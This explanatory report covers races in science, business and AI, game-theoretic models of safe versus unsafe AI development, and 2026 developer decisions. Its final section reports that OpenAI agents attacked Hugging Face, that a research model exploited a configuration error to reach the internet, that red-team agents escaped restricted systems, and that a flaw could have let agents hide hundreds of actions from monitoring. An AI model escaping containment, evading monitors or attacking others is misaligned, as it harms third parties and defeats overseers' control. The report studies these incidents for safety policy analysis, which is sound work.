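Scientists who lose a race often abandon the project, so there is usually no record of what they lost. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, found an exception in structural biology, where researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Journals require them to upload each shape to the Protein Data Bank, a shared archive, before publication. The archive keeps the upload secret until the paper comes out, or for a year if no paper does. So if two teams upload the same protein, or a very similar one, before either result is public, they must have worked independently. The team whose result comes out first wins.

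Hill and Stein found 1,611 such races between 1999 and 2017, involving about 5% of all projects. In one, a team at Leiden University collected its experimental data seven months before a team at the University of California, Irvine. But the Irvine team uploaded its structure a week before the Leiden team, and its result came out two months earlier. *Science* published the Irvine paper, which received 52 citations in five years. The Leiden team lost its lead and published in a less prominent journal, where its paper received 39 citations, 43% of the pair's total.

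That outcome was fairly typical:

| Outcome | Winning teams | Effect of coming second |
|---|---|---|
| Project leads to a publication | 88% | 2.6 percentage points lower |
| Paper appears in a top-ten journal | 32% | 6 percentage points lower |
| Citations in five years | 29 on average | 21% lower |
| Paper is in the most-cited tenth for its year | 15% | 3.6 percentage points lower |

The losing team gets 79 citations for every 100 the winner gets, or 44% of their combined total, whereas the loser gets nothing in the early patent-race models.

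Teams from the top 50 universities won slightly more often than they lost. Based on their past records, winners would also be expected to get about 6% more citations than losers, regardless of who finished first. Adjusting for differences like these barely changed the estimates, so most of the gap between winners and losers seems to come from the order of finishing.

Editors create much of the citation gap between winning and losing papers. When both teams publish, the losing paper gets 16% fewer citations, but only 4% fewer after Hill and Stein control for the journal. Top journals seem to accept a losing paper only if it was already far along in review when the winner's result came out.

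Losing also affects scientists' later work. Over the next five years, members of losing teams received 20% fewer citations to their other papers, and those who had been publishing for seven years or less received 34% fewer. Losing scientists published about as many papers as the winners but were about 6% less likely to upload another structure.

All of these losers had finished their project before they learned the result. Teams that found out earlier, after collecting their data but before uploading a structure, took 1.4 years longer to get from data collection to upload. They often added structures and analysis, and some built on the winner's findings. A team that is well behind may therefore face a larger penalty, but it also has more chance to turn its project into something different.

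The split of citations also depends on reputation. A well-known laboratory that beats a little-known one gets 65% of the pair's citations, but a little-known laboratory that beats a well-known one gets only 46%, so the loser is still cited more.

Structural biologists overestimate both the risk of losing a race and the penalty for losing. Hill and Stein surveyed 822 of them, who on average put the chance of being beaten by a rival between submission and publication at 27%. In the archive, it is about 3%. They also expected a losing paper to get 59% fewer citations than the winner, almost three times the actual penalty. Only 9% of the people invited took part, and those who worry about rivals may have been more likely to answer. But the respondents still appeared too pessimistic when Hill and Stein compared their answers with the projects most like the one in the survey.

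Racers choose their speed before they know what second place will bring, so their choice depends on what they expect. With s = 1.5, the dilemma zone in the model of Han and colleagues would end at a disaster risk of 0.78 if the winner took the whole prize. By the formula for a divided prize, it would end at 0.56 if racers expected the split in the survey, and at 0.41 if they expected the actual split of citations.

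### Does racing lower quality?

A researcher can feel pressure to hurry without seeing any rival. *Researcher's Dilemma* (Bobtcheff, Bolte and Mariotti, 2015) models two researchers who each have an idea in private and decide how long to develop it. More work makes the result more valuable, up to a point, but whoever publishes second gets nothing. In the simplest case, each should publish when the percentage growth in the result's value has fallen to the rate at which the rival is likely to publish. As an invented example, suppose that a result is worth m × e^(−m/4) after m years of work, which is highest after four years. A researcher with no rival would work for four years. If the rival has ideas at a rate of one every four years, both should publish after two years, and if the rate is three every four years, after only one. When the two differ in ability, the one who has ideas more often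 waits longer, because the other is less of a threat. Losers in structural biology keep a good share of the credit, so the model's assumption that they get nothing probably exaggerates the hurry there.

The hurry is still large enough to measure. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, used the same archive to test whether the most attractive projects are also the most rushed. They estimated how attractive each project looked in advance by predicting its citations from facts known before anyone had solved the structure, such as the type of protein, the organism it came from and the number of papers already written about it. The predictions account for only about 18% of the variation in actual citation rankings, but scientists choosing a project cannot know exactly how it will turn out either.

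The archive also includes objective measures of each structure's quality: how much detail the experiment captured, how well the proposed shape fits data that the scientists set aside for checking, and how many bond angles are probably mistakes. Hill and Stein combined these into a single index.

They then compared projects at the 90th percentile of predicted citations with projects at the 10th. The projects with higher predicted citations were 3.8 percentage points more likely to be in a race, up from about 6%. Scientists typically took 1.8 years from collecting the data to uploading the structure, and they finished these projects about two and a half months sooner. The resulting structures were about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality. If quality follows a bell curve, a drop that large would move an average structure into the bottom quarter.

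Larger structures tend to have lower quality, but allowing for size reduced the effect on quality by only about a tenth, so it probably doesn't arise just because attractive proteins are harder to solve. The effect on quality also remained, though smaller, when Hill and Stein compared different projects by the same senior scientist, but the difference in time was then no longer statistically significant.

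Publicly funded groups that try to map as many kinds of protein as possible provide a better test. They publish papers on only about a fifth of their structures, so they have much less reason to care about coming first. The quality of their work fell less steeply on more attractive proteins than other researchers' work did, which suggests that difficulty isn't the whole explanation. They also spent slightly longer on attractive projects than on less attractive ones.

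Hill and Stein also ran a survey experiment with researchers in several fields, randomly varying how competitive an imaginary project seemed. Those who thought they had more competition expected to work faster and do fewer quality checks. This supports the idea that competition itself causes the rushing, although researchers may not act in the laboratory as they say they would.

So researchers cut corners even in a race where the loser gets 44% of the citations. Unlike a disaster in the race models, though, this is damage that other scientists can repair. Later teams usually produce a better structure of the same protein, for about $120,000 each time. Hill and Stein estimate that repairing rushed work has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since the archive opened in 1971.

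### Do pioneers keep their markets?

In the 1980s, research on consumer and industrial goods seemed to show that pioneers, the firms that enter a market first, had a large advantage. Golder and Tellis (1993), in *Pioneer Advantage*, calculate that pioneers in the most widely used data had an average market share of 29%. Pioneers also made up 70% of the market leaders in those data.

But the data covered only businesses that had survived. If half of all pioneers failed and the survivors had an average share of 29%, the average for all pioneers would be 14.5%, counting each failure as zero. Golder and Tellis summarise a study of Iowa newspapers between 1836 and 1976 that shows the same problem. In markets that succeeded, the first newspaper lasted longer than the second, but across all markets the two lasted equally long.

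The businesses in the data also described themselves, and more than half chose "one of the pioneers", including direct competitors in the same market. A successful follower may come to believe that it was first once the true pioneer has disappeared.

Golder and Tellis instead used published records to find the first firm to sell each of 50 kinds of product, and followed about 500 brands. Almost half of the pioneers failed, and their average market share was much lower than in the earlier studies. The firms that became early market leaders did far better in the long run, although they entered 13 years after the pioneer on average. For mainframe computers, the gap was only two years. Remington-Rand made the first sale in 1951, IBM followed in 1953, and by 1955 IBM dominated the market.

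Identifying the pioneer still takes some judgement. Xerox, for example, can count as a follower in the copier business or as the pioneer of a narrower market within it.

In a later study by the same two researchers, early leaders had almost three times the market share of pioneers and very rarely failed, according to the Los Angeles Times (1996). This does not show that a firm should wait, because a firm counts as an early leader only if it succeeds in leading the market, whereas a pioneer counts even if it fails. The comparison leaves out firms that entered at the same time as the early leaders and failed, much as the older data left out failed pioneers. The study does show that a firm can start late and still succeed.

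Even in the research most favourable to pioneers, the first brand did not take the whole market. Golder and Tellis cite a study of surviving brands in which the second brand to enter had a market share 71% as large as the first's. If those were the only two brands, they would split the market 58% to 42%, close to the split of citations between winning and losing teams in structural biology.

Whether the pioneer stays in front depends partly on how much the technology improves after the pioneer enters the market. In the 36 product categories covered by *Deconstructing the Pioneer's Advantage*, pioneers had lower market shares and failed more often where later entrants could benefit more from newer technology. They also did worse where customers cared more about quality, and better where customers cared more about variety. *Late Mover Advantage* (Shankar, Carpenter and Krishnamurthi, 1998)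 gives the example of Gillette, which overtook Star, the pioneer in razors, through a series of innovations.

A firm that reaches the top can stay there for decades. In 1983, the magazine *Advertising Age* checked 25 brands that had led their markets in 1923 and found that 19 were still in first place. This is evidence that an established lead can last, at least for products such as soup, paint and chewing gum. It is weaker evidence that entering first helps, although writers on pioneers have often used it that way. The list was drawn from brands that were already leading, including some, such as Gillette, that had not entered their markets first.

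Technology that changes quickly gives followers more opportunities. Lerner (1997), in *An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race*, found that disk drive makers innovated more when they were behind the leader. This is hard to reconcile with models in which a follower slows down or drops out. It fits better with models in which the leader has less to gain from the next invention.

### How often does the lead change in AI?

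The lead in AI has been even less stable. Epoch AI (2026), a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into one index of capability. It counted 17 changes of lead from February 2024 through June 2026. The median time in first place was about seven weeks.

Some of this turnover may come from the timing of releases. Suppose two firms improve at the same steady rate and each releases a new model every 14 weeks, halfway between the other's releases. Every new model would take first place, and the lead would change every seven weeks even though neither firm was gaining on the other. Frequent changes are a sign that the gap between rivals is smaller than the improvement from one model to the next, but they don't show that the firms keep overtaking each other in their underlying research.

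An index can also rank only models that somebody has tested, so a firm with a much better unreleased model could have a longer lead than outsiders can see.

Still, followers have repeatedly taken the lead instead of dropping out, so the record does not look like preemption by a small lead. They may have stayed in because they expect to make money even in second place, or because one good model is enough to overtake the leader.

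The index measures only what models can do, and the firm with the best model may not have the most customers or revenue. A business that has built its software around one model may not want to switch to a better one that could itself be out of date in seven weeks. Golder and Tellis mention this kind of lock-in as a possible advantage for pioneers. It could let a firm keep its revenue after losing its lead in capability, but it could also prevent a new leader from earning much before the next one arrives.

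The money AI firms earn from their current products is like the round benefit b in the race models, not the prize B. We can't infer from the frequent changes in the capability lead how a prize for reaching some later target would be divided, or whether there will be one.

### Could a lead start to compound?

Leads in AI might last longer if AI systems did much of the research that produces their successors. The firm with the best system would then improve faster than its rivals, so its lead would grow. Whether this happens depends on how the rate of improvement changes as the technology advances.

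Suppose that one firm's technology is at a level of 1.01 and its rival's is at 1, and that neither can copy the other. If each firm's growth is proportional to its level, both grow exponentially. They improve by the same percentage in any given time, and the 1% lead remains 1%. Now suppose that growth is proportional to the square of the level, because better technology also speeds up each further percentage improvement. A firm that starts at level x then reaches 1/(1/x − t) at time t. The formula gives these levels (calculated here):

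| Time | Leader's level | Follower's level | Leader's level divided by follower's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.01 | 1 | 1.01 |
| 0.5 | 2.04 | 2 | 1.02 |
| 0.9 | 11.1 | 10 | 1.11 |
| 0.98 | 99 | 50 | 1.98 |
| 0.989 | 910 | 91 | 10.0 |

At time 0.9, the leader is still only 11% ahead. The leader's level then goes to infinity at a time of about 0.990, and the follower's does so at 1. Nothing real can grow without limit, so the formula must fail before then, but it shows how a lead that looks harmless for most of the race can become very large near the end.

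The follower reaches every level about 0.01 units of time after the leader, so the lead measured in time does not grow. The delay is also about 0.01 under exponential growth if both versions start at the same speed. If the target is a fixed level of technology, compounding therefore does not lengthen the time by which the leader wins. It does widen the gap in technology between the two firms during that time, but this matters only if the leader can use its temporary advantage to win customers permanently or to stop the follower from catching up.

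Under the same formula, a firm seven weeks ahead of its rival would be only 13% above the rival's level when its own curve was a year from going to infinity. It would be at twice the rival's level with seven weeks to go, and at ten times that level with about five days to go. A firm that had spent years trading places with its rivals could suddenly have a decisive advantage without ever being more than seven weeks ahead.

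Copying would weaken this effect, because a follower that learns from the leader's results can improve faster than its own technology would allow. Growth could also depend less strongly on the current level. If growth were proportional to the square root of the level, the original 1% lead would shrink to less than 0.2% after 10 units of time.

Current evidence does not show that AI has reached the point where a lead would keep growing on its own. Cunningham and colleagues (2026) find that the feedback from AI to AI research is not yet strong enough to sustain itself. Feedback sustains itself only if each improvement leads to another at least as large. Suppose that each one leads to another only 60% as large (an invented figure). An extra 1% then brings a further 0.6%, then 0.36% and so on, for a total of 2.5%. A small lead would more than double, but it would then stop growing unless something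 else added to it.

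## What would make safe development the winning choice?

Safe development wins if cutting corners no longer brings a developer to the prize first, or if arriving first is worth little more than arriving second. Taking away some of an unsafe developer's regular income has almost no effect in a short race. Researchers have instead modelled measures that change the unsafe developer's speed, the strategies open to its rivals, the chance of catching it in time, or the difference in payoff between winning and losing.

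### Slowing down the unsafe developer

A sanction can decide a short race if it makes the unsafe developer slower than the safe one. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2021) studies developers that are always safe and sanction a rival after every round in which it was unsafe. In the next round, the sanction lowers the rival's speed by s_β and the sanctioner's by s_α. Possible sanctions include reporting misconduct to the authorities or the press and refusing to collaborate with the offender.

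Suppose that in the running example, with s = 1.5, a sanction costs the unsafe developer 1 step per round and the sanctioner 0.3. (The payoffs are worked out here from the article's formulas.) Nobody has broken a rule before the first round, so the unsafe developer covers 1.5 steps in it and its rival covers 1. From then on, the unsafe developer covers only 0.5 steps per round and the sanctioner covers 0.7. The sanctioner reaches the target after about 142 rounds, when the unsafe developer has covered 72 steps. At a disaster risk of 0.6, the payoffs per round are:

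| | Rival is safe and sanctions | Rival is always unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe and sanctions | 51 | 71.5 |
| Always unsafe | 1.7 | 30.8 |

Being safe and sanctioning is now the best reply to either rival. The dilemma has gone, because the unsafe developer no longer wins.

At s = 1.5, the sanctioner wins only if the sanction slows the unsafe developer by over half a step per round more than it slows the sanctioner. Otherwise the unsafe developer still wins, but later. For example, if both lose a full step per round, the sanctioner stops advancing and the unsafe developer finishes in 198 rounds instead of 67. Its prize is then worth about 50 per round instead of 150, and the selection threshold falls from 0.78 to about 0.60. If both lose at least 1.5 steps per round, neither finishes, and safe play is risk dominant throughout the dilemma zone. Han and colleagues conclude that a strong sanction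 can help even if it is very inefficient.

A safe developer seems to have little reason to impose such a sanction. It loses about 1 per round if it stands still to delay its rival, but would earn 0.6 by staying safe and letting the rival win. The sanction in the table that takes less from the sanctioner avoids this problem, because the sanctioner wins the prize.

Sanctioners can also disappear when every developer is safe. They then earn the same as developers that never sanction, so their numbers drift at random. If too few are left, unsafe developers can spread again. In part of the dilemma zone, Han and colleagues find a cycle in which sanctioners replace unsafe developers, other safe developers replace the sanctioners, and unsafe developers return.

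An effective sanction works even where the developers would be better off without it. At a disaster risk of 0.1, two unsafe developers earn 69.3 each, but a sanctioner earns 71.5 against an unsafe rival. Developers imitate whoever earns more, so sanctioning spreads, and they end up with only 51 each. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation, a fair label only if we ignore any harm to outsiders.

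### Speeding up safe developers

Rewards avoid over-regulation, according to Han and colleagues. A rewarding developer is always safe and helps a safe rival go faster, for instance by sharing knowledge or staff. The help raises the rival's speed by s_β and lowers the helper's own by s_α. If two such developers help each other and the values are the same as before, both move at 1 + 1 − 0.3 = 1.7 steps per round, which is faster than an unsafe developer. The selection threshold for rewarding developers is

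1 − (1 + s_β − s_α)/(3s),

or 0.62 in this example, compared with 0.78 without rewards.

Unfortunately, a safe developer gains by accepting help and giving none. It moves at 2 steps per round while its helper moves at 0.7, so it wins the whole prize and averages 201 per round, while the helper averages 1. Helpers therefore die out, although they may first displace unsafe developers and make room for other safe ones. In the simulations, rewards reduced unsafe development more than sanctions did only when helping slowed the helper a lot but sped up the receiver much more, as when the helper lost 1.5 steps and the receiver gained 3.

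At low disaster risk, unsafe developers still dominate a population that includes helpers, which Han and colleagues consider the desired result. They recommend rewards when the risk is unknown and say sanctions may work better when it is clearly high, as with new aircraft or medical products. But under their payoffs, unsafe development is not always the better outcome. In the example, two developers that help each other earn 86 per round, while two unsafe ones earn 77 even if a disaster is impossible. With help this effective, mutual help would be best for the developers at any disaster risk, but they would miss out on it because helpers are so easy to exploit.

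### Pledges that bind only those who sign

Developers could also agree to be safe before the race starts. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, let any developer offer such a pledge, which takes effect only if its rival signs too. Signing costs a small amount per round. Developers that refuse may be unsafe without punishment, while a signer that breaks its word loses speed in later rounds. The model has five kinds of developer (the names are invented here):

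| Developer | Signs? | If both have signed | If not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcer | Yes | Safe, and sanctions a breach | Unsafe |
| Keeper | Yes | Safe, but never sanctions | Unsafe |
| Cheat | Yes | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Open risk-taker | No | – | Unsafe |
| Safe non-signer | No | – | Safe |

An open risk-taker cannot beat an enforcer by refusing to sign, because the enforcer is then also unsafe from the first round. They tie, and with s = 1.5 each expects (1 − p_r) × 77, as two open risk-takers would. Two enforcers get 51 each, minus the cost of signing. Ignoring that cost, this report calculates that enforcers are risk dominant when 51 > (1 − p_r) × 77, which is also the condition for the collective threshold. So between these two strategies, imitation favours safety whenever safety is better for the developers as a group.

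A pledge lets a developer know what its rival intends before anyone has moved. The conditionally safe developer in the original race doesn't know this in advance, so it responds a round too late.

In the simulations, open risk-takers dominate when disaster risk is low, enforcers dominate in the lower part of the dilemma zone, and safe non-signers dominate when risk is high. Han's 2022 overview compares the agreement with sanctions on every unsafe developer. Both policies make unsafe development rarer in the dilemma zone, but only the sanctions also suppress it in the innovation zone.

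Han and colleagues think that pledges avoid over-regulation. To apply sanctions only where they are needed, a regulator would have to know the disaster risk and the speed advantage in advance, which is difficult with a new technology. With pledges, developers decide for themselves whether safety is worth it. But they would base that decision on their own losses, so if most of the harm fell on outsiders, they might refuse to sign when society most needed them to.

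Pledges also become harder to arrange as the number of developers grows. If each developer is 90% likely to sign, the chance that all of them sign is 81% with two developers but only 59% with five. Han and colleagues leave agreements among more than two developers to future work.

### Could enforcement survive the end of the race?

How well a pledge works depends on the penalty for breaking it. In the simulations, cheats reappear if punishing them is too great a burden on the enforcers. Participants who keep the pledge but leave the punishing to others make this worse. An outside institution can punish cheats instead, but its penalty has to slow them down enough. Han and colleagues test penalties of 1 and 0.5 steps per round. With a penalty of 1, the cheat in the running example falls to half the speed of its rival and loses. With a penalty of 0.5, both move at the same speed after the first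 round, so the cheat keeps its half-step lead and still wins, but in 99.5 rounds instead of 67. This delay makes cheating unprofitable only if the disaster risk is above about 0.5 (calculated here).

A penalty on speed is useless once the race is over. Like a developer with a conditionally safe rival, a signer can stay safe until the last round, then be unsafe and take the whole prize before anyone can slow it down. At a disaster risk of 0.6, it would earn about 100 per round by doing this, compared with 51 for keeping the agreement. This problem could not appear in the simulations because none of the five strategies cheats in this way.

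A penalty can deter late cheating only if it puts the prize itself at risk. For example, an audit after the finish could disqualify an unsafe winner, in which case nobody would get the prize. With a safe rival and a disaster risk of 0.6, a 17% chance of disqualification is enough to deter a developer from being unsafe throughout, but the chance has to be about 50% to deter it from being unsafe only in the last round (both figures were calculated for this report). The audit therefore has to be most reliable when a developer was unsafe only in the last round, which is also when there is the least unsafe behaviour to find.

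Vaccine developers face a check of this kind, since they need official approval before they can sell anything. Han and colleagues contrast this with AI, where the winner can usually deploy its product without approval. They also say pledges have the advantage that ordinary contracts could enforce them. But enforcing a contract that takes the prize away from the winner would require a court or regulator that is still stronger than the winner.

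### Catching a breach in time

In the race modelled by Han and colleagues, an unsafe developer that is caught loses only one round's income, but detection is more powerful if it gives a rival time to respond. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that agree to pause developing the most advanced AI when one is six months ahead. The follower initially gets 81% of its progress by copying the leader. It has less to copy as it closes the gap, so if it secretly carried on, it would need 12 months rather than six to catch up with a leader that had stopped. The leader would have those 12 months, minus the time it needs to restart, to discover the breach and respond.

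Such an agreement can hold only if the monitoring needed to deter a breach costs neither country more than it gains from the pause. In Gan's example, this requires a response time of at least 6.9 months. But computing power keeps doubling every six months during the pause, so a country that cheats later can advance faster. The response time falls below 6.9 months in month 19, and from then on the agreement cannot hold, even though the gap in capability has not changed. By month 24, the follower would need only 5.7 months to catch up.

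Halving the cost of monitoring would extend this limit to almost 32 months, and doubling it would rule out an agreement from the start. If both countries did equal amounts of safety research and could verify it, the limit would be 25.5 months, because cooperation would be worth more to them. None of these limits is close to the five-year pause in Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for an agreement between the United States and China.

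More equal rivals have less time to respond. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader, it could catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Gan's numbers come from an illustrative scenario with assumed payoffs, so the exact dates mean little. But the reason for the time limit applies beyond this scenario, because the longer a pause lets computing power build up, the faster cheating becomes.

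### Giving away the prize

Under a windfall clause, developers promise in advance to donate a share of any enormous profits to good causes. Bova and colleagues add this promise to the model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which the leader's safety is its lead in capability divided by the hostility between the teams. Let τ be the share that the winner gives away, and let k measure how the teams feel about the donations, from 0 if they like them as much as winning to 1 if they find them as bad as a disaster. The clause multiplies hostility by

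(1 − τ)/(1 − kτ).

This is less than 1 whenever k is less than 1, so the clause reduces the risk as long as the teams prefer the donations to a disaster. The leader is completely safe once the reduced hostility is no greater than its lead.

An earlier example had a lead of 0.2 and a hostility of 0.8, which left a 75% chance of disaster. If k is 0.4 and the teams promise half of the prize, hostility falls to 0.5 and the chance of disaster to 60%. If they promise 83%, hostility falls to 0.2 and the leader can be completely safe. The leader's expected payoff then rises from 0.25 to 0.67, although it gives most of the prize away, because it no longer has to risk a disaster to stay ahead. (These figures are worked out here from the model's formulas.)

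The leader gains from joining only if the teams don't dislike the donations too much, which in this example means k can be at most 0.8. Bova and colleagues find that developers are usually willing to sign before they know who is ahead, and more so when the race is more dangerous. The clause takes effect only if every competitor signs, so that no one can benefit without joining.

This works only if the loser values the donations. In Han and colleagues' model of a short race, a promise that only shrank the prize would change nothing, but a promise to share it with the runner-up would help.

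The payment also falls due only after a team has won. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that the winner might by then be powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings and keep the money. If both teams expected this to happen half the time, the promise of 83% would have the same effect as a promise of 42%, and the chance of disaster would be 64% instead of zero (calculated here). *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* mentions forms of cooperation that start before anyone has won, such as shared safety tests and joint attempts to find weaknesses in AI systems.

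### A few well-connected developers

So far, every developer has been equally likely to race against and copy any other. Cimpeanu and colleagues place developers in networks, where each races against and copies only its neighbours. A grid where each developer has four or eight neighbours makes almost no difference. Unsafe development becomes much rarer in scale-free networks, where most developers have few links and a few hubs have many. It is rarest in these networks when a developer's neighbours also tend to be linked to each other.

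Hubs seem to help because a safe hub earns more as its neighbours copy it, whereas an unsafe hub earns less. Suppose that the disaster risk is 0.5 and a hub has 40 neighbours. With the payoffs of the running example, an unsafe hub earns about 3,050 in total from its races when all its neighbours are safe, but only 1,540 once they have copied it. A safe hub earns 24 when all its neighbours are unsafe, but 2,040 once they have all become safe. This depends on hubs earning more because they compete in more races. When Cimpeanu and colleagues divide each developer's earnings by its number of neighbours, the benefit of the network almost disappears.

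In the model, some developers are then made permanently safe, starting with the best connected (the hubs). In a short race with a disaster risk of 0.5, unsafe development falls sharply once the hubs are safe, and making less connected developers safe has much less additional effect. At a disaster risk of 0.1, where unsafe development is better for the group in the model, unsafe development declines more gradually. In a long race, making only the largest hub, or 0.1% of the population, safe is usually enough to make everyone safe. This can be too effective, because developers become safe even when they would earn more by taking risks.

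Somebody would have to persuade or pay the hubs to be the first to develop safely, because a safe hub in the example would earn 0.6 per race instead of 38.5 until its neighbours followed. This result may also not apply to the most advanced AI. If a handful of companies all compete directly with each other, they form a fully connected network, where structure does not help.

### What AI developers did in 2026

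Anthropic had promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. In February 2026, it changed this policy so that it would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The new policy fits the model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which a leader can be only as safe as its lead allows. The old promise was closer to the strategy of the always-safe developer, which dies out in the dilemma zone.

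In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for other companies, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. These commitments resemble the voluntary pledges in the model, but they cover inspection rather than speed. Evaluators could make a breach easier to detect. To restrain the race as the modelled pledges do, the companies would also have to agree on a pace and on a penalty that could take away a violator's lead.

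OpenAI slowed down without any such agreement. In August, it stopped part of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). The pause came after OpenAI's own agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face and early evidence suggested that OpenAI's next model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities. OpenAI said the stricter security had caused significant costs and delays, the two burdens that safety carries in the race models. The expanded monitoring alone added an estimated 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models.

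OpenAI paused training again in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to reach the internet. Reuters (2026) then reported, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, that the company had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Training resumed on 1 October after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had AI agents try to break out of its restricted systems, and they found previously unknown flaws that let them reach the internet.

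These decisions contradict the simplest prediction for the dilemma zone, that nobody slows down alone. They fit better with a developer that has raised its estimate of its own disaster risk, since both pauses followed incidents involving OpenAI's models. The race models leave out such changes because they keep the disaster risk fixed. Together, the pauses lasted only about three and a half weeks, half the median time that a model has recently held the lead in Epoch AI's index, so they are weak evidence about whether a company would accept a delay if it were certain to lose first place as a result.

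Rivals would also need to know that the precautions are real. On 22 October, the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research reported several weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. One could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting the safeguards it relies on, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.
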